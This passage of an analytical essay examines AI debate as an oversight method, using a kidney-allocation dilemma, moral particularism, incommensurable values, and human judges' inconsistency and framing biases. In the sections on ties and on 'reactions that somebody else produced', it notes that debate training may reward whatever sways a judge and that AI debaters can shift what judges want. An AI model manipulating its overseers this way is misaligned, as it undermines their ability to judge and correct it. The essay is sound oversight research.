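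To show the second judge that she is wrong, Bob has to find a false step. The facts are correct, and both judges agree that waiting counts. He can only dispute the figure of 3, which isn't false if her own reaction is the authority on it. The result of the debate therefore depends on who judges it, so a developer who chooses the judge partly determines the result.

The people in the experiment disagreed in much the same way, choosing Patient A in 52.9% of answers and Patient B in 47.1%. Many held fairly steady, opposing views, so most of the disagreement wasn't carelessness. Participants saw the pair up to twenty times over two weeks and, on average, gave their more usual answer 86.4% of the time. Tossing a coin for each answer would give about 59%.

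In other cases the weights don't matter. In one pair, both patients had waited five years, but one would gain more years of life, had a dependent relative, could work afterwards and was less overweight. Anyone who thinks these things count in a patient's favour, by however much, has to choose that patient, and respondents did so in 99.7% of answers. A judge can check a decision like this without first agreeing on w. Irving and Askell hoped an AI system would look for actions of this kind.

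*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), which used similar dilemmas to compare AI models with people, notes that these dilemmas omit the medical compatibility, logistics and regulations involved in real allocation. Some of these factors would give the judge more to check, and compatibility might settle the choice before anyone had to make a value judgment.

### Reasons that change from case to case

Moral particularists doubt that a judge can safely approve even a claim like "A longer wait counts in a patient's favour" on its own. PhilPapers' *Moral Particularism* summarises the view of Jonathan Dancy, the leading particularist, that a reason in one case may be no reason in another, or may even count for the other side. Dancy calls this holism about reasons. The opposite view, atomism, is that a reason must remain a reason, and count for the same side, wherever it appears.

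Dancy notes that borrowing a book is normally a reason to return it to the lender, but perhaps not if the lender stole it from a library. Similarly, Patient A's five-year wait for a kidney may count for nothing if he has waited that long because he twice turned down a suitable one so that he could travel. A judge who saw only the leaf about waiting would approve it and could not detect the mistake from it.

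In *Moral Particularism*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dancy writes that the strongest defensible version of particularism holds that good moral judgment doesn't depend on moral principles, though some may exist. He compares principles to crutches that a morally sensitive person wouldn't need and that might lead them into error. If that is right, a tree of general principles is a poor way to justify a moral decision, even if each principle sounds convincing.

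Generalists, who think moral judgment does depend on principles, can answer that a principle may include exceptions, such as that waiting counts unless the patient chose to wait. Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons?*, adds that Dancy's examples involve reasons that rest on deeper ones, and that it is hard to see how some of these deeper reasons could vary between cases. That an action makes an animal suffer, for example, seems always to count against it. Waiting time may matter only because everyone should get a fair turn, and a patient who refused two kidneys has already had his turn. The deeper principle would then explain the exception. Weak particularism, a middle position that Cullity and Holton discuss in *Particularism and Moral Theory*, holds that some considerations count in favor of an action in one case and against it in another, while others always count the same way. A judge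 who accepted this could rely on some value leaves without knowing their context, but would have to know which ones.

Debate can work without settling this dispute, because Bob sees the whole case and can tell the judge about the refused kidneys. Decomposition is harder, since the person who answers "Does a longer wait count?" may see only that question. Even in a debate, the judge has to take Bob's silence as evidence that there is no exception, and nobody can list in advance all the exceptions he should have looked for. But particularism is an objection to judging the pieces separately, and a judge can often avoid doing that. The facts about the two patients fit in a five-row table, so one person can consider them together.

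Breaking a moral judgment into smaller questions doesn't have to distort it. *Thinking too much* found that listing reasons changed students' opinions of jam, but *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022) found no such effect on moral judgments. Participants judged 25 scenarios and answered questions about the considerations involved, some before giving their verdict and some after. The order made no detectable difference in any scenario. The researchers guess that people had already thought through those considerations on their own. The participants could see each whole scenario as they answered, so the result is weak evidence about judges who see only a fragment.

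### Values without a common scale

Giving each judge a figure for w assumes that waiting and extra years of life can be measured on one scale. The philosopher Ruth Chang has argued that some values have no such scale, even though people can still compare them. Suppose an official has thought hard about the two patients and can't say that either has the better claim. If their claims were equal, a small improvement to one should make it the better claim. So if the doctors now say that Patient B would gain twenty years and one month, and the official still doesn't think that B has the better claim, the two claims weren't equal before.

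Chang concludes that such options are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Some philosophers conclude from the same kind of case that the options can't be compared. Others say that "better" is too vague for there to be a definite answer here, as "bald" is for some heads.

On any of these accounts, debate can eliminate options that are clearly worse than another but can't choose among the rest. In the vacation example, Alice had to open with the best destination because Bob would otherwise name a better one. Suppose the choice is instead between Patient A, Patient B, and a third patient who is exactly like B but would gain an extra month. Alice can't safely open with B, because Bob would name the third patient. She can open with either A or the third patient, because Bob can't name a better option than either. If the rules still make the judge name a winner, training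 will reward whatever swayed the judge, such as good phrasing. Letting the judge declare a tie would help, as long as everyone understands that an extra month may not break the tie.

This is less serious than it sounds if the judge can recognise such cases. When neither patient has the better claim, giving the kidney to either one isn't a mistake, and the hospital can toss a coin. But an official who can't choose may be looking at two claims on a par or may not have thought long enough, and the two situations feel the same. AI systems also have difficulty with this. *Who Gets the Kidney?* reports that extra training made models more willing to be undecided, but that they still misjudged when indecision was appropriate.

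### A judgment supported by other judgments

Bob has one way to argue against the judge who set w at 3, which is to ask her about other patients. He can ask whether someone who has waited a year longer should get a kidney ahead of someone who would live two years longer, if they are otherwise alike. Her figure implies yes. If she says no, she has contradicted herself and must change either the figure or her answer.

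Reflective equilibrium, a term philosophers take from John Rawls, is the state a person reaches by going back and forth between principles and judgments about particular cases, adjusting either one, until they all fit together. A judgment in reflective equilibrium is justified by its fit with everything else the person believes about what matters. Such a judgment is awkward to put into a claim tree because its justification has no leaf at the bottom that supports the rest.

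Spot checks can partly test whether an official's judgments are consistent. If the official has made 200 judgments about patients, they form 19,900 pairs. If 5% of those pairs conflict, checking 59 at random gives a 95% chance of finding a conflict. If only one pair conflicts, a random check of that size will almost certainly miss it, but an opponent who knows the pair can name it, and the official then has only two judgments to compare. Some conflicts don't show up in pairs. The official may prefer one patient to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first, with no contradiction between any two of those preferences. An opponent needs to name only three judgments to point out such a conflict, even though there are about 1.3 million ways to choose three from 200.

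Debate needs short proofs, and inconsistency often has one. Because consistency doesn't, the official can conclude only that a capable opponent looked for a conflict and didn't find one.

A conflict also doesn't show which judgment to give up. One official might lower w, and another might keep it and change her mind about the patient who would live two years longer. Both would then be consistent but still disagree about the kidney. Consistent judgments can also be prejudiced. Someone who gave less weight to every patient from one part of town would pass all the spot checks, so an opponent would have to object to the prejudice itself.

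Irving and Askell use "reflective equilibrium" for the answer a person would give without their limitations. They warn that the idea may break down for real people, whose values they don't expect to be philosophically consistent. They take comfort that debate doesn't require consistency, since two debaters can try to convince a judge who relies on intuition and emotion. But with such a judge, there is less reason to think that the winning answer is the one the judge would have reached after ideal reflection.

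### Whether people give the same answer twice

If the judge's reaction determines the right answer, it matters whether the judge would react the same way tomorrow. In Boerstler and colleagues' second, larger experiment, 82 participants repeated their usual answer, on average, more than 99% of the time for three pairs that nearly everyone agreed about and 86% to 88% of the time for three controversial pairs.

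In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern with 404 people over three to five sessions. People changed their answers about 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when each option in a pair had some advantage over the other. A judge's reaction is therefore least reliable in these cases, where a debate would most depend on it.

Some of this inconsistency is easy to fix by asking the judge several times. If a judge gives a certain answer 87% of the time, and each answer is independent, the majority of five answers will match it about 98% of the time. But Keswani and colleagues found that people's answers changed for different reasons. Some people seemed to vary at random, while others came to rely on fewer facts about the patients. A person may also have reconsidered and reached a better view, in which case averaging the new answers with the old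 ones would be a mistake, so someone has to decide which answers to use.

Repeating a question doesn't help if the way it is presented pushes all the answers in one direction. In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. In one scenario, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless somebody flips a switch to divert it to a sidetrack, where it will kill one person. In another, the only way to save the five is to push a man into the boxcar's path.

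People rated flipping the switch 3.2 on average if they read about it first, and 4.2 if they had just read about the push, on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). Only 24% rated the two acts as morally the same if they saw the switch first, compared with 45% if they saw the push first. The order affected philosophers no less than other people. Telling people to reflect or making them wait fifteen seconds didn't reduce the effect, and it was no smaller among philosophers who claimed expertise on exactly these problems.

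Wording had an even larger effect. In a choice between two responses to a disaster, 79% of philosophers took the riskier option when the outcomes were described as deaths, but 32% did when the same outcomes were described as people saved. One possible defence is that "200 people will be saved" can mean "at least 200", which would make the safer option look better. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt this, partly because people who knew about this kind of experiment should have understood that the numbers were exact.

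Ratings of the push hardly moved, from 5.5 to 5.2, so these results don't show that every moral judgment is easily changed. Mainly, ratings of the less clear-cut case shifted to match the other. The evidence on whether order affects belief in general principles is also mixed. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) found that the order of the cases changed how many philosophers later endorsed the principle that killing someone as a means is worse than killing them as a side effect. The later experiment found no such change among philosophers.

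A debater who understands order effects can choose which comparison the judge hears first. The opponent can warn the judge, but the philosophers who knew about framing were as susceptible to it as the others, so a warning may do little. A better safeguard is to give the same arguments to different judges in different orders. If the verdict depends on the order, that leaf of the debate should not count as settled. This test would detect an order effect but would not show which verdict to keep, because neither order is neutral.

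### Reactions that somebody else produced

AI debaters may also be very good at changing what a judge wants. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and people tried to change opinions on British policy questions in written conversations with a median length of 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, who had picked the topics they expected to argue best. AI systems still moved people's opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale. Among people who began by opposing a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders.

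The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from making more claims. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited one to human speed and length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims was a better predictor of how far opinions moved than the number of accurate claims. Whether people thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they read was inaccurate.

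No opponent was there to correct the false claims, so this wasn't a test of debate. Debate rules can also limit how much debaters say, as Barnes and colleagues' character limit did. And opinions about policy depend on facts as well as values, so some of the shift in opinion may have come from people learning facts. Still, an opponent can use a record to correct a misstated fact, but has no such record to use when a debater makes a judge care more about waiting time. Under the view that the judge's reaction is the authority, the new reaction has as much standing as the old one.

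In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the team asked 2,782 of the participants for their opinions again. The AI systems' effect on this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. A verdict given straight after a debate might therefore reflect a preference that will mostly have faded by the following year. For a decision about a tunnel, a supervisor could ask the judge again after a few months before acting on the verdict, but a donated kidney won't last that long. Irving and Askell's fallback of doing nothing doesn't help with the kidney either, because leaving it unused is the worst choice for both patients.

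### Agreeing on a rule

Two judges who can't find a false step in each other's arguments may still agree on how to decide. The best-known experiment in using AI to help people agree is the "Habermas Machine", which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). It involved 5,734 participants. People in small groups each wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements, a second predicted how each person would rank them, and the system picked the winner of this simulated election. The group then criticised the winning statement, and the system revised it.

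Participants tended to prefer these statements to ones by human mediators, and groups were less divided afterwards. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, an essay about the system, says that the system at first gave majority and minority opinions proportionate weight, but gave minority opinions more than their share after processing the criticisms.

People's views can converge when they exchange reasons, at least for a while, so some of the disagreement between judges may not be permanent. But a statement that everyone endorses can leave the hard question unresolved. A group could agree that hospitals should consider both waiting time and years of life gained, and still disagree about how much weight to give each.

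Later work has questioned whether agreement is the right aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's objection that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation, which is for people to reason freely with one another. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) looks for voting rules that would guarantee minorities some influence in every possible group, because a rule that works well on average can still fail a minority in a particular discussion. People may also refuse to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study of 1,850 Germans who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it, although they hadn't seen what such a system produces.

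*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* recounts how the United States revised its rules for allocating donor kidneys, without AI. In the early 2000s, the system considered time on the waiting list and expected years of life gained. Critics asked whether it was unfair to older people and whether it ignored how urgently some patients needed a transplant. After twenty years and many rounds of public consultation, officials adopted a formula that weighs ten variables. Doctors and patient groups widely praised it.

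If a formula like that puts Patient A ahead for the kidney, a judge can check the records, repeat the calculation and confirm the result in a few minutes, as a judge could with the town's rule for the bridge. But someone who would have given waiting time a different weight can repeat the same calculation, find no mistake, and still think the kidney went to the wrong patient.
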